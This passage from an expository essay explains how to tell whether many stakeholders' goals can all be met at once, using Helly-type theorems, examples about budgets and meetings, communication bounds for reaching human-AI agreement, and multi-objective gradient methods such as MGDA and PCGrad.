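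One of their examples reaches this limit with four versions. One stakeholder wants versions 1 and 2 to handle at least 60% of requests between them, another wants the same for versions 1 and 3, and a third wants it for versions 2 and 3. A fourth wants version 4 to handle at least 30%. Any three of them can agree, so a developer could test every pair and every triple without finding a problem. For instance, a mixture of 70% version 1 and 30% version 4 suits everyone except the stakeholder who cares about versions 2 and 3. But all four can't be satisfied together. The three demands for 60% add up to 180% and count each of the first three versions twice, so those versions must handle at least 90% of requests, which leaves at most 10% for version 4.

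To find a conflicting group, Teh and Goldberg drop stakeholders one at a time. If the remaining stakeholders still have no acceptable mixture, the dropped one stays out. Otherwise, that stakeholder goes back in. After one pass through the list, the remaining stakeholders form a minimal conflict set. No mixture is acceptable to all of its members, so a developer willing to leave a few stakeholders unsatisfied has at most m candidates to consider at each step.

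In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how much work it takes to determine whether any mixture is acceptable to everyone when stakeholders only answer yes or no to proposed mixtures. They call a conflicting group of at most m stakeholders a "Helly witness". Their randomized method samples some stakeholders, works out their exact limits, proposes a mixture that suits them, and makes anyone who objects more likely to be in the next sample. When stakeholders greatly outnumber versions, the method has to work out the limits of only a small fraction of stakeholders. But they also prove that, for any method that is always right, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, because a conflict may involve only a few people and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

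Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more versions, any non-random procedure that questions only K of n stakeholders can choose a mixture rejected by everyone it did not question, even though another mixture would have suited all n. Random sampling does much better. In their simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, the best mixture for a random sample of 120 was rejected, on average, by fewer than ten more stakeholders than the best possible mixture.

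This is useful when m is small. If a developer treated every reply a language model might write as a separate option and chose probabilities for all of them, Helly's theorem would still apply, but the limit on the size of a conflicting group would be larger than any real group of stakeholders.

### Separate limits on each issue

If each stakeholder sets a separate limit on each issue and every combination is available, then the whole group can agree whenever every pair can, however many issues there are. Suppose some colleagues have to fix the start time and length of a meeting, and each gives a range of start times and a range of lengths. Each colleague's acceptable set is then a rectangle, or a box if there are more issues. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every issue. So if every pair of colleagues can agree, their ranges of start times overlap in pairs, and by the argument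 for a line, some start time suits everyone. By the same argument, some length suits everyone too. As Berg and colleagues note, we can then combine the two.

The limits must not depend on each other. Someone who will come early only if the meeting is short breaks this condition, because their acceptable set has a slanting or stepped edge. The town councillors set separate limits, but under the budget, spending less on one project means spending more on another.

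It also matters that every combination is available. Suppose the only slots are an hour at 9:00, an hour at 15:00, half an hour at noon and an hour and a half at noon. One colleague cannot start before 10:00, a second cannot start after 14:00, a third needs at least 45 minutes, and a fourth can spare at most 75. Each rejects exactly one slot, and no two reject the same one. Any three can therefore agree on the slot that the other one rejects, but no slot suits all four. An hour at noon would suit them all if it were available. According to *Fractional discrete Helly for pairs in a family of boxes* (2025), Halman proved in 2008 that when only certain outcomes are available, checking every group of 2d boxes is enough for d issues. This example has two issues, start time and length, so it is enough to check groups of four, while checking only groups of three would miss the conflict.

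For convex sets in general, restricting issues to whole-number values can require checking larger groups. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (Su and Zerbib, 2017) cites a theorem by Doignon that if there are d such issues and every group of 2^d stakeholders can agree on an outcome, then all the stakeholders can. Smaller groups may not be enough. For example, three yes-or-no questions have eight possible packages of answers. If eight stakeholders each reject a different package and accept the rest, any seven can agree on the package that the eighth rejects, but all eight cannot agree.

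When some pairs disagree, settling each issue separately can produce an outcome that few people accept. *Approval Voting in Product Societies* (Mazur, Sondjaja and colleagues, 2017) describes five people choosing the start time and length of a meeting. One majority prefers a later start, and a different majority prefers a shorter meeting. If both majorities get their way, only one person accepts the resulting meeting, although other combinations would suit two.

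### Settling for part of the group

A group may be content with an outcome that satisfies most of its members. Berg and colleagues study this through approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They call a group (k, m)-agreeable if every set of m members includes k who can agree on an outcome. When each member's acceptable outcomes form an interval on a line, they prove that some outcome satisfies at least (k − 1)/(m − 1) of the group.

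One example is a street with fourteen restaurants, where each resident eats only at the five nearest to home. Any three residents make fifteen choices in total, so at least two of them must share a restaurant. The residents are therefore (2, 3)-agreeable, and at least half of them eat at the same restaurant.

The theorem can be proved by treating each person's interval as a meeting that needs a room from its left end to its right end. Meetings get free rooms in order of their left ends, and a new room opens only when all the others are in use. If w rooms open, w meetings were in progress when the last one opened, so some outcome satisfies w people. Two people in the same room never agree, because their intervals don't overlap. The k − 1 fullest rooms therefore cannot contain k people who all agree, so together they hold at most m − 1 people, an average of at most (m − 1)/(k − 1) per room.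 No other room holds more than that average. The w rooms hold all n people, so w must be at least n(k − 1)/(m − 1).

A town with two equal camps that share no restaurant would also be (2, 3)-agreeable, and no restaurant would attract more than half of the residents. One half is therefore the best possible guarantee.

In other spaces, even complete agreement among pairs may guarantee much less than unanimity:

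| Acceptable sets | Share satisfied by some outcome if every pair agrees |
|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | everyone |
| Boxes, with every combination available | everyone |
| Arcs of a circle | more than 1/2 |
| Up to two intervals each on a line | at least 1/3 |
| Disks in a plane | at least 1/4 |
| Any convex sets in a plane | no fixed share |

Times of day, seasons and compass directions all lie on a circle, and we can place the housemates' programmes on one too, around a clock. At a tolerance of 0.3, each housemate accepts an arc between two neighbouring programmes, with Cleo's running from Evening through the night to Morning. Every two arcs meet, but no point lies on all three. Mazur and colleagues cite a theorem by Hardin that in a (k, m)-agreeable group on a circle, some outcome satisfies more than (k − 1)/m of the members. When every pair can agree, k = m = 2, so some outcome satisfies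 more than half. They also show that if every three members of a group can agree on both the length and the time of year of a conference, some choice suits at least two thirds of the group.

When options lie on a circle, as the months of the year do, agreement within every smaller group doesn't guarantee that everyone can agree, however large those groups are. Suppose twelve colleagues are planning an annual event, and each is away for a different month. Any eleven of them can meet in the month when the twelfth is away, but no month suits all twelve. The minimal conflict set is therefore the whole group, and the same would be true of 365 colleagues who are each away on a different day.

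If we instead arrange the programmes along a line from Morning to Evening, Cleo's acceptable set has a gap in the middle. In *Double-Interval Societies* (2013), Klawe, Nyman and colleagues studied groups in which everyone accepts two separate intervals, such as workers with two possible shifts, or voters who like both party purists and politicians who work across party lines. They proved that if every pair agrees, some outcome satisfies more than 26.8% of the group. In the worst cases they found, the most popular outcome satisfied one third of the group. One such case was a group of twelve in which no outcome satisfies more than four people. They conjectured that one third was the true limit, and Su and Zerbib later pointed out that this follows from theorems by Tardos and Kaiser. When every pair agrees, there are three outcomes such that everyone accepts at least one of them, so one of the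 three satisfies at least a third of the group.

The figure for disks comes from a similar theorem by Danzer, with four outcomes instead of three. A stakeholder's acceptable set is a disk if they accept everything within a certain distance of one ideal point, as the villages did with their bus stop. So in a plane, pairwise agreement implies some wider agreement when the acceptable sets are round, but almost none when they are long and thin like the 100 lines.

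### When only some groups agree

Helly's theorem requires every group of d + 1 to agree, which is a lot to ask of a large population. The fractional Helly theorem relaxes this. If a share α of all groups of d + 1 stakeholders can agree, and their acceptable sets are convex, then some outcome satisfies at least a share β of all the stakeholders, where

β = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d+1))

The survey *Helly-type Problems* (2021) credits the theorem to Katchalski and Liu and its sharp version to Kalai. With two issues, if 90% of triples can agree, β is 1 − 0.1^(1/3), or about 0.54, so some outcome satisfies at least that share of the stakeholders. If 99% of triples can agree, β is about 0.78. For the 100 lines, α and β are both 0. Because α is the share of triples that can agree, a random sample of triples is enough to estimate it.

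The guaranteed level of support falls quickly when fewer groups can agree. Using this theorem, Berg and colleagues extended their result to convex sets in more dimensions. If every group of four people includes three who can agree on two issues, then at least a quarter of all triples can agree, which guarantees an outcome acceptable to about 9% of the population. Su and Zerbib conjectured that the true share of the population is at least a third.

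For boxes in d dimensions, if enough pairs agree, some fixed share of the group must have a common outcome, and there is no need to check larger groups. *A fractional Helly theorem for boxes* (2014) shows that the share of agreeing pairs must be above 1 − 1/d. As that share approaches 100%, so does the share of the group with a common outcome. Suppose 50 people care only about when a meeting starts, and each insists on a different time, while another 50 care only about its length, and each insists on a different length. Everyone in one half can agree with everyone in the other, so about half of all pairs agree, but no meeting satisfies more than two people. *Extremal results on intersection graphs of boxes in R^d* (2014) also notes that when the share of agreeing pairs is at or below 1 − 1/d, there may be no point in more than d of the boxes.

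If at least two of every three people can agree, some outcome on a line must satisfy at least half of the whole group. The guarantee is weaker for boxes, where each person accepts a range of outcomes on each of d issues. Abrahams, Lippincott and Zell (2009) prove in *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* that some outcome satisfies at least 1/(2d) of the group, which is a quarter for two issues. They also give examples with two issues in which no outcome satisfies more than three people out of eight, so the best possible guarantee for two issues is between 1/4 and 3/8.

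Restricting the available outcomes affects partial agreement less than it affects unanimity. When there are d issues that take whole-number values, guaranteeing unanimity may require checking groups of 2^d goals. *Helly's Theorem* (2015) reports a result by Bárány and Matoušek that agreement within groups of d + 1 is enough to guarantee an outcome that satisfies some fixed share of the goals. With ten issues, that means groups of 11 instead of 1,024.

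### When acceptable sets are convex

Abrahams and colleagues describe convexity as a way of requiring voters to be reasonable, because it means that anyone who accepts two positions also accepts every compromise between them. This is plausible for temperatures, budgets and distances, where the halfway point is usually no worse than the worse of the two ends. It is less plausible when a plan has to be coherent. People may accept driving on the left or on the right, but not in the middle, and half the money for a bridge may buy nothing anyone can use. Berg and colleagues thought convexity was a sensible assumption in one dimension but were less sure about it in several.

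If acceptable sets can have any shape, checking every smaller group is not enough to show that the whole group has a common outcome. The colleagues planning their annual event would have the same problem if the months lay on a line, since most of their acceptable sets would then have a gap. A few gaps matter less when there are many options. If each acceptable set consists of at most three intervals on a line and every pair of people has an acceptable outcome in common, the results that Su and Zerbib cite guarantee an outcome acceptable to at least a seventh of the group.

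Allowing mixtures is one way to get convex sets. Choo and colleagues give an example with three versions of a system and three stakeholders. No single version meets everyone's standard, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% of the three does. With mixtures allowed, the sets are exactly convex when the standards concern averages, such as a rate of harmful replies. This is true even for risk-averse stakeholders, provided they judge a mixture by its expected utility.

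Mixing can fail for people who care how much the results vary. A hospital might accept either version of a chatbot for all its patients, but refuse a mixture because it wants every patient to get the same treatment. Mixing also works better for repeated decisions than for one-time decisions. If the town in the last section drew lots for its only temple, one of the worshippers would still get nothing.

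## How the cost grows with the number of stakeholders

A thousand housemates who share a thermostat have only one number to choose. If they share a pot of money, they have to decide how much each person gets, so every housemate adds a number. By Helly's theorem, the size of the groups we have to check depends on how many independent numbers there are, so it grows with the number of housemates for the money but not for the thermostat.

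### Dividing a budget

Suppose some departments share a budget and each needs 40% of it. Any two can have what they need, but three would need 120%. If each needs 10%, the budget covers ten departments but not eleven. In general, k departments that each need a share s of the budget can all have what they need if and only if k × s is at most 1.

The smallest failing group can therefore be as large as we like, so checking groups up to any fixed size can miss a conflict. If each department needs 1% of the budget, the budget can cover any 100 departments but not 101, and somebody who checked every group of 50 or fewer would find nothing wrong.

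This is consistent with Helly's theorem. Eleven departments have ten independent shares to choose, so the theorem requires checking groups of eleven, which here means all the departments together.

Let a department's loss be the fraction of its need that goes unmet. The group does best by splitting the money equally. Once the departments' total need exceeds the budget, this gives a compatibility cost of 1 − 1/(n × s), where n is the number of departments and s is the fraction of the budget each one needs.

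| Departments | Cost if each needs 40% | Cost if each needs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If each department needs 10%, adding an eleventh leaves every department 9% short of what it needs, which they might barely notice. If each department instead had a project that fails with less than the full 10%, adding the eleventh would raise the cost from 0 to 1.

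Adding up the needs is much easier than going through the groups. Checking pairs fails because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how much of the budget remains. Two departments that need 10% each leave 80% of the budget for others, and two that need 40% each leave 20%, but both pairs have a compatibility cost of 0.

When the needs differ, adding them from largest to smallest until the total passes 100% still finds the smallest failing group. If one department needs 60% and twenty others need 5% each, that group has ten members, and every failing group includes the department that needs 60%. The method depends on departments reporting their needs honestly, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

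An assistant that serves a whole team involves both kinds of choice. Its refusal policy is a single decision that applies to every user, so a twentieth user adds an opinion about it but no new setting. The users have to divide its computing time, however, and a twentieth user needs a share of it. They may also have to divide requests among versions of the assistant. Teh and Goldberg's limit on the size of a conflict depends on how many versions the developer has, and that number grows with the number of users if each brings their own version. If each also wants that version to answer at least 10% of requests, eleven users cannot all be satisfied.

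Decisions about money are not always the harder case. Suppose a thousand citizens must divide a town's budget among three projects, and each has a favourite division. However many citizens there are, they have only two numbers to choose, because the third project gets the rest.

### When loss is distance from an ideal

Suppose that each stakeholder has one ideal point, every point is available, and loss is the distance from the ideal. As in the bus stop example, two stakeholders can agree at tolerance ε exactly when their ideals are at most 2ε apart. So if every pair can agree at ε, all the ideals are within 2ε of each other, and the group can adopt any member's ideal without anyone's loss exceeding 2ε, however many members there are.

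This gives one person everything they want, which is hardly fair, but sometimes a group can do no better. Suppose three villages are spaced evenly around a lake on a 12 km ring road. Any two villages are 4 km apart by road, so they can share a stop 2 km from each. The best stop for all three is in one of the villages, 4 km from the other two, because moving it towards one neighbour takes it further from the other.

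The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works when some stakeholders lose more per kilometre than others. The group should then adopt the ideal of the stakeholder who loses the most per kilometre. Suppose two stakeholders lose a and b per kilometre, with a ≥ b. Because they can agree at ε, their ideals are at most ε/a + ε/b apart, so the second loses at most ε × b/a + ε ≤ 2ε at the first's ideal. When only certain places are available, the villages' limit of 3ε also holds for a whole group, which can use any available place within ε of one member's ideal.

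In ordinary space, with no lake in the way, the group can do better than 2ε. Put the three villages at the corners of a triangle with sides of 4 km. Each pair can still meet at 2 km, and the centre of the triangle is about 2.31 km from all three, or 1.155 times what a pair needs. Jung's theorem, from 1901, shows that three or more stakeholders in a plane never need more than this. If the largest distance between any two points of a set in d dimensions is D, a ball of radius D × √(d/(2(d+1))) covers the whole set. Here D is at most 2ε, so some outcome gives everyone a loss of at most

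ε × √(2d/(d+1))

The proof in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on convex geometry, starts by drawing a ball of that radius around every point. A point shared by all the balls is the centre we are looking for, and by Helly's theorem such a point exists if every group of d + 1 balls shares a point.

The rest takes a little algebra. For such a group, let r be the radius of the smallest ball that covers its points. The centre of this ball must be a weighted average of the points on the surface, because otherwise we could shift the centre towards them and shrink the ball. Say there are m of these points, with weights λ₁ to λ_m that add up to 1. Pick one of them, number j, and take the weighted average of its squared distances to all m. Multiplying out gives exactly 2r². But its distance to itself is 0, and its distance to each of the others is at most D, so

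2r² ≤ (1 − λ_j) × D²

Adding these inequalities for all m points gives 2mr² ≤ (m − 1)D². Since m is at most d + 1, r is at most the radius in the theorem.

| Independent numbers to choose | Highest possible cost for the group | Stakeholders needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | 2 |
| 2 | 1.155ε | 3 |
| 3 | 1.225ε | 4 |
| 10 | 1.348ε | 11 |
| 100 | 1.407ε | 101 |

The worst case is always a group whose ideals are all equally far apart. *A note on diameter-Ramsey sets* (2017) points out that a radius of D/√2 is enough in any number of dimensions. *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) states both the theorem's upper limit and its lower limit, which is D/2. So if the worst pair needs exactly ε, the group needs at least ε and less than 1.414ε. Having many issues does not hurt a small group much. Three ideal points always lie in a plane,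 so three stakeholders need at most 1.155ε even with a hundred issues to settle.

A growing group can still become harder to satisfy, because a newcomer's ideal may be far from everyone else's. But then the newcomer is incompatible at ε with at least one existing member, so checking pairs will reveal the conflict.

### Why the 100 lines escape the bound

The last section's example of 100 stakeholders, each of whom accepts only the points on one line, seems to contradict this. Every pair has a point they both accept, so ε and 2ε are both 0, yet no outcome suits more than two of the stakeholders.

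Let a stakeholder's loss be the distance from the outcome to their line, without scaling it from 0 to 1. The lines of stakeholders 1, 11 and 100 form a triangle, and the point that minimises the largest of their three losses is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside it. The circle's radius is about 39.7, so every outcome is at least 39 units from at least one stakeholder's line, even though every pair of stakeholders can agree perfectly.

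The bound fails because these stakeholders have no single ideal point. Stakeholder 3 is equally happy anywhere on its line, including (8, 15), which also suits stakeholder 5, and (103, 300), which also suits stakeholder 100. Adopting "stakeholder 3's ideal" could therefore mean choosing (8, 15), which is about 92 units from the nearest point that stakeholder 100 accepts.

Budgets are an exception for the same reason. A department that needs 10% accepts any split of the remaining 90%, just as the stakeholder whose job needs 1% of a computer's time accepts any split of the other 99%. The thousand citizens are better off than the eleven departments because each citizen has a view about the whole division, which narrows the range of divisions each will accept.

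### The cost of reaching agreement

A larger group may also have to talk for longer. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication N agents need to agree about M objectives. The agents can be people or AI systems. Each objective f_j gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and each has some private information. They exchange messages, update their beliefs and stop when, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

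Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects on objective j. Agreement thus means that any two agents' estimates are probably close. If the objective is the harmlessness of a chatbot's reply, a human rater who expects 0.80 and a model that expects 0.83 agree at ε = 0.05. (This ε is a gap between two estimates, not a tolerance for loss.)

Agreement in this sense is different from having compatible goals. Ana, Ben and Cleo could agree on every number in their table of losses and still have no programme that all three accept at a tolerance of 0.3. Eleven departments can know one another's needs perfectly and still be 10% short. Conversely, three people may be content with a plan while disagreeing about how well it will work. Nayebi's results are about the effort of forming a common estimate and don't settle whether any outcome scores well on all the objectives.

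The main lower bound is of order

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

For some objectives and starting beliefs, no way of communicating can guarantee agreement with fewer bits than a constant times this number. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bits needed, while doubling the number of agents quadruples them. Precision has a smaller effect, since a tenfold reduction in ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the total.

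The N² is open to doubt. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the work, uses an objective that is a sum of numbers the agents know privately, and gets N² by adding up the communication each pair needs separately. But one message can serve many pairs. The agents could all send their numbers to one of them, who adds them up and sends back the total. For 100 agents that takes 198 messages, although there are 4,950 pairs. The setup seems to allow this, since Nayebi's framework lets agents broadcast and the protocol behind the upper bound has them relay messages. In this example, the communication needed appears to grow in proportion to N. It still depends on M, since unrelated objectives need separate totals.

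The shortcut works because each estimate is a single number. If everyone's estimate is within ε/2 of one agent's, any two estimates are within ε of each other, so there is no need to compare every pair. Goals do not allow this shortcut, because two goals can each be compatible with a third and still conflict with each other.

The cost also depends on how the agents communicate. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson proved that two honest, rational people who start from the same prior beliefs can reach approximate agreement by exchanging a number of bits of order 1/(δε²), however much each of them knows. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) describes cases in which agents who keep announcing what they currently think best take exponentially longer to reach a lasting agreement than they would by sharing what they had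 seen.

### The price of having every pair agree at once

Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, within a number of messages of order

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states for the largest task. The first term covers the messages the agents need before their beliefs are consistent with a common starting point. The second covers the conversation from there, using a result of Aaronson's for N agents, and most of its N⁷ comes from the step from pairs to the group.

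Suppose 20 agents talk until each pair has only a 1% chance of disagreeing. There are 190 pairs, so if they were independent, the chance that at least one pair disagrees would be about 85%. For N agents, Nayebi therefore requires each pair to fail with probability at most δ/N². There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance of any failure is below δ/2, whether or not the pairs are independent. With 20 agents and δ = 1%, each pair can have at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of failing.

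The number of messages grows with 1/δ², so replacing δ by δ/N² multiplies it by N⁴. Another factor of N² comes from assuming the worst network, a ring in which messages pass from neighbour to neighbour, and the last factor of N was already in Aaronson's result. If everyone can reach a central agent directly, the same formula gives N⁵. The factor of M³ arises because there are M conversations and each must be M times as reliable, which multiplies the number of messages by another M².

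These guarantees are upper bounds for particular methods, so they can be much larger than what the agents actually need. For two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose standards (ε and δ both one half), Nayebi calculates a bound of roughly 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps. This bound is very loose, and two such agents could need far fewer steps. There is firmer evidence that agents who learn by sampling need an enormous number of samples when their beliefs differ only about an extremely rare state, because they are so unlikely to come across it.

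### Are "all human values" too many to encode?

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and developers must reduce or prioritize the objectives. The lower bound supports this conclusion less than it seems to.

The bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. With a million objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes. With all eight billion people as agents, a single objective would need about 50 exabytes because of the N² factor, compared with about 13 gigabytes if everybody could report to one centre.

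The communication required grows exponentially only when the number of objectives does, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every possible state of the world. The theorem cannot settle whether human values are like that, but it seems unlikely. Somebody who dislikes cruelty dislikes it in countless situations, and a system that has learned this does not need a separate message about each one. Training on existing text also gives a language model a great deal of information about what people want before anyone starts to instruct it.

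All the agents in this framework estimate the same M objectives. If every stakeholder has a personal objective, M is at least N, so the lower bound grows as N³, or as N² if a central agent collects the reports. Either rate is a burden for a large population, though far slower than exponential growth.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Nayebi's with a different argument. If human feedback can carry only limited information about what people value, then collecting more feedback of the same kind cannot reduce the error below a certain level, and the capacity of the channel has to grow with the complexity of the values. This supports the claim that complicated values are harder to convey, but again leaves open how complicated they are.

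*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, communication could not reveal the correct weights, because no correct weights exist. This is an objection to adding the objectives into one score. It applies less to Nayebi's framework, which keeps the M objectives separate, or to a list of separate minimum standards, though somebody would still have to choose the standards.

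In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi stood by the conclusion and advised developers to pick small sets of objectives. That should reduce the communication needed, and a short list may be enough for an AI system that only writes code. Deciding what to leave out is harder when the objectives belong to different people. Eleven departments that each need 10% could solve their problem by dropping any one of them, but the bound gives no basis for choosing which.

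## Pareto fronts and improvement directions with many objectives

The housemates chose from a list of finished outcomes. A developer training a model for several objectives instead changes it in many small steps, and can check at each step whether some small change would improve every objective at once. Such a change nearly always exists for two objectives, but with three or more, there may be no change that improves them all, even if every pair has a change that improves both.

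### Steps that improve everything

Suppose a model has d adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient of an objective is the direction in this d-dimensional space in which a small step improves the objective fastest. (When the objective is a loss, textbooks usually point the gradient the other way, towards the fastest increase.) If g is the gradient and s is a small step, the objective improves by about

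g · s = |g| × |s| × cos(angle between g and s)

The step helps if it is less than 90 degrees from the gradient and harms if it is more.

Take three gradients of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The sum of any two lies halfway between them, 60 degrees from each, so a step in that direction improves both. It also points directly away from the third. All three gradients add up to zero, so for any step s,

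g₁ · s + g₂ · s + g₃ · s = 0

The three improvements add up to zero, so no step can improve all three objectives, even though each pair has a step that improves both.

The same can happen at much milder angles when there are more objectives. If the step is the sum of m gradients of length 1, objective i improves by 1 from its own gradient, plus the sum of that gradient's cosines with the other m − 1 gradients. If each of those cosines is above −1/(m − 1), their sum is above −1, so every objective improves.

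This bound cannot be improved, because m unit gradients spread as evenly as possible attain it. For m = 4, these point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. The gradients add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is m + m(m − 1)c, which must be zero, so c = −1/(m − 1).

| Objectives | Cosine that every pair must exceed | Angle that every pair must stay below |
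|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 11 | −0.1 | 95.7° |
| 101 | −0.01 | 90.6° |

With 101 objectives, gradients that are almost at right angles, with pairwise cosines of −0.01, can leave no step that improves every objective. Chance alone is unlikely to produce this in a large model, because two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.0001 of zero. But the gradients of real objectives are not random, because they come from the same model and often from the same data.

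The bound requires gradients of equal length. If two gradients 120 degrees apart have lengths 10 and 1, a step along their sum makes the second objective worse. Rescaling both to length 1 fixes this. Objectives can also fail the bound and still be improved together. Gradients at 0, 85 and 170 degrees include a pair with a cosine of −0.98, far below the −0.5 in the table, yet a step at 85 degrees improves all three objectives.

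### An exact test

A step that improves every objective exists unless zero lies in the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves this. One half of the proof works like the 120-degree example. If a weighted average of the gradients is zero, the same weighted average of the improvements is zero for every step, so the improvements cannot all be positive.

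For the other half, suppose zero is outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull closest to zero. Then every gradient satisfies

g_i · p ≥ |p|²

If some gradient did not, we could move slightly from p towards it and get closer to zero, which contradicts the choice of p. So a small step along p improves every objective.

When zero is in the hull, the current point is called Pareto stationary. If the objectives are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained, every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point is not always Pareto optimal.

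The steps that improve one objective fill one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex set. By Helly's theorem, if every group of d + 1 objectives can be improved together, all of them can. Here d can be the number of dimensions the gradients span. The parameter count would be too large to help when a model has a billion parameters and ten objectives. If 101 objectives all depend only on how long and how formal a reply is, their gradients span at most two dimensions, and checking triples is enough.

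There is also a way to settle the question from pairs. The squared length of a weighted average of gradients is

|λ₁g₁ + … + λ_m g_m|² = the sum over all i and j of λ_i λ_j (g_i · g_j)

so the products g_i · g_j contain everything needed to tell whether any weighted average is zero. For 101 objectives there are 5,151 of them, counting each gradient's product with itself. As with the departments' shared budget, the numbers settle what a yes or no for each pair cannot. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, use this to save memory. In their experiments, a version that needed only these products took up 87% to 93% less memory than one that stored every gradient.

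### The minimum-norm method

The point p in the proof is also the basis of a training method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) describes the steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each objective at the current point.
2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that is closest to zero.
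3. Take a small step along it and repeat, stopping if it is zero.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives an equivalent description, in which MGDA picks the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives, minus a penalty of half the step's squared length.

When two gradients of length 1 are 120 degrees apart, their shortest weighted average lies halfway between them and has length 0.5. A small step along it improves both objectives equally. With three gradients of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two, the shortest weighted average is zero, so MGDA stops. For any number of objectives, each sufficiently small step is guaranteed to improve all of them until MGDA reaches a Pareto stationary point.

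MGDA can stop too early when one stakeholder is already satisfied. Suppose that A has 40% of the computer's time, C has 2% and the rest is idle. C needs only 1%, so a little more or less time makes no difference to it and its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on C makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so MGDA stops, even though A could use the idle time without making anyone worse off.

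Small gradients cause a milder version of this. Quinton and Rey give the example of three gradients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (a, a). When a is between 0 and 1, MGDA steps along (a, a). If the third objective is nearly satisfied and a is 0.01, the other two improve a hundred times more slowly than at a = 1.

Training also adds noise, because developers usually estimate gradients from a small random batch of data. MGDA computes its weights from the same noisy estimates that it then averages, so the errors need not cancel out over time. Researchers have developed versions that handle this noise, and *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) gives better guarantees on how fast they converge, using a proof produced by AI.

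Another recent variant divides the parameters into blocks and runs MGDA on each block separately. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves that the combined step improves every objective unless the step in every block is zero. But every block's step can be zero even when some change to the whole model would improve every objective. Suppose there are two parameters, each in its own block, and two objectives with gradients (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). The gradients have opposite signs for each parameter, so neither block moves. A small, equal increase in both parameters would improve both objectives, since each gains more from one parameter than it loses from the other.

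### Removing conflicts pair by pair

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a different approach called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". They define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. A small step can still improve both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They argue that conflict does the most harm when one gradient is much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply, because a step then helps the dominant objective less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients.

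PCGrad takes each gradient in turn and compares it with the others in random order. Whenever the current version of g_i has a negative cosine with some g_j, PCGrad removes the part that points against g_j:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) × g_j

This leaves g_i at right angles to g_j. PCGrad processes every gradient this way, then takes a step along the sum of the results.

With two objectives, a small enough PCGrad step never makes either worse. If both losses are convex and the gradient of their sum does not change too abruptly, PCGrad ends up either at the smallest total loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. It also improved results by more than 30 percentage points in a set of simulated robot tasks.

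With three objectives, removing one conflict can bring back another. With the gradients again at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, removing the first gradient's conflict with the second turns the first to 30 degrees, where it still conflicts with the third. Removing that conflict turns it to −30 degrees. It then conflicts with the second again, at an angle of 150 degrees, wider than the original 120.

The random order makes the three adjusted gradients cancel out a quarter of the time. Otherwise, PCGrad takes a step that improves one objective and worsens another by the same amount. Quinton and Rey give a less symmetrical example, with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Again, no step improves all three objectives, but PCGrad moves by (0.6, 0) on average, which steadily worsens the third.

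Yu and colleagues extend their convergence result to more objectives, but the result depends heavily on their assumption that PCGrad's step stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients. It also concerns only the total loss, so individual objectives can still get worse. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad depends heavily on its random ordering in practice, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

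### What has replaced them

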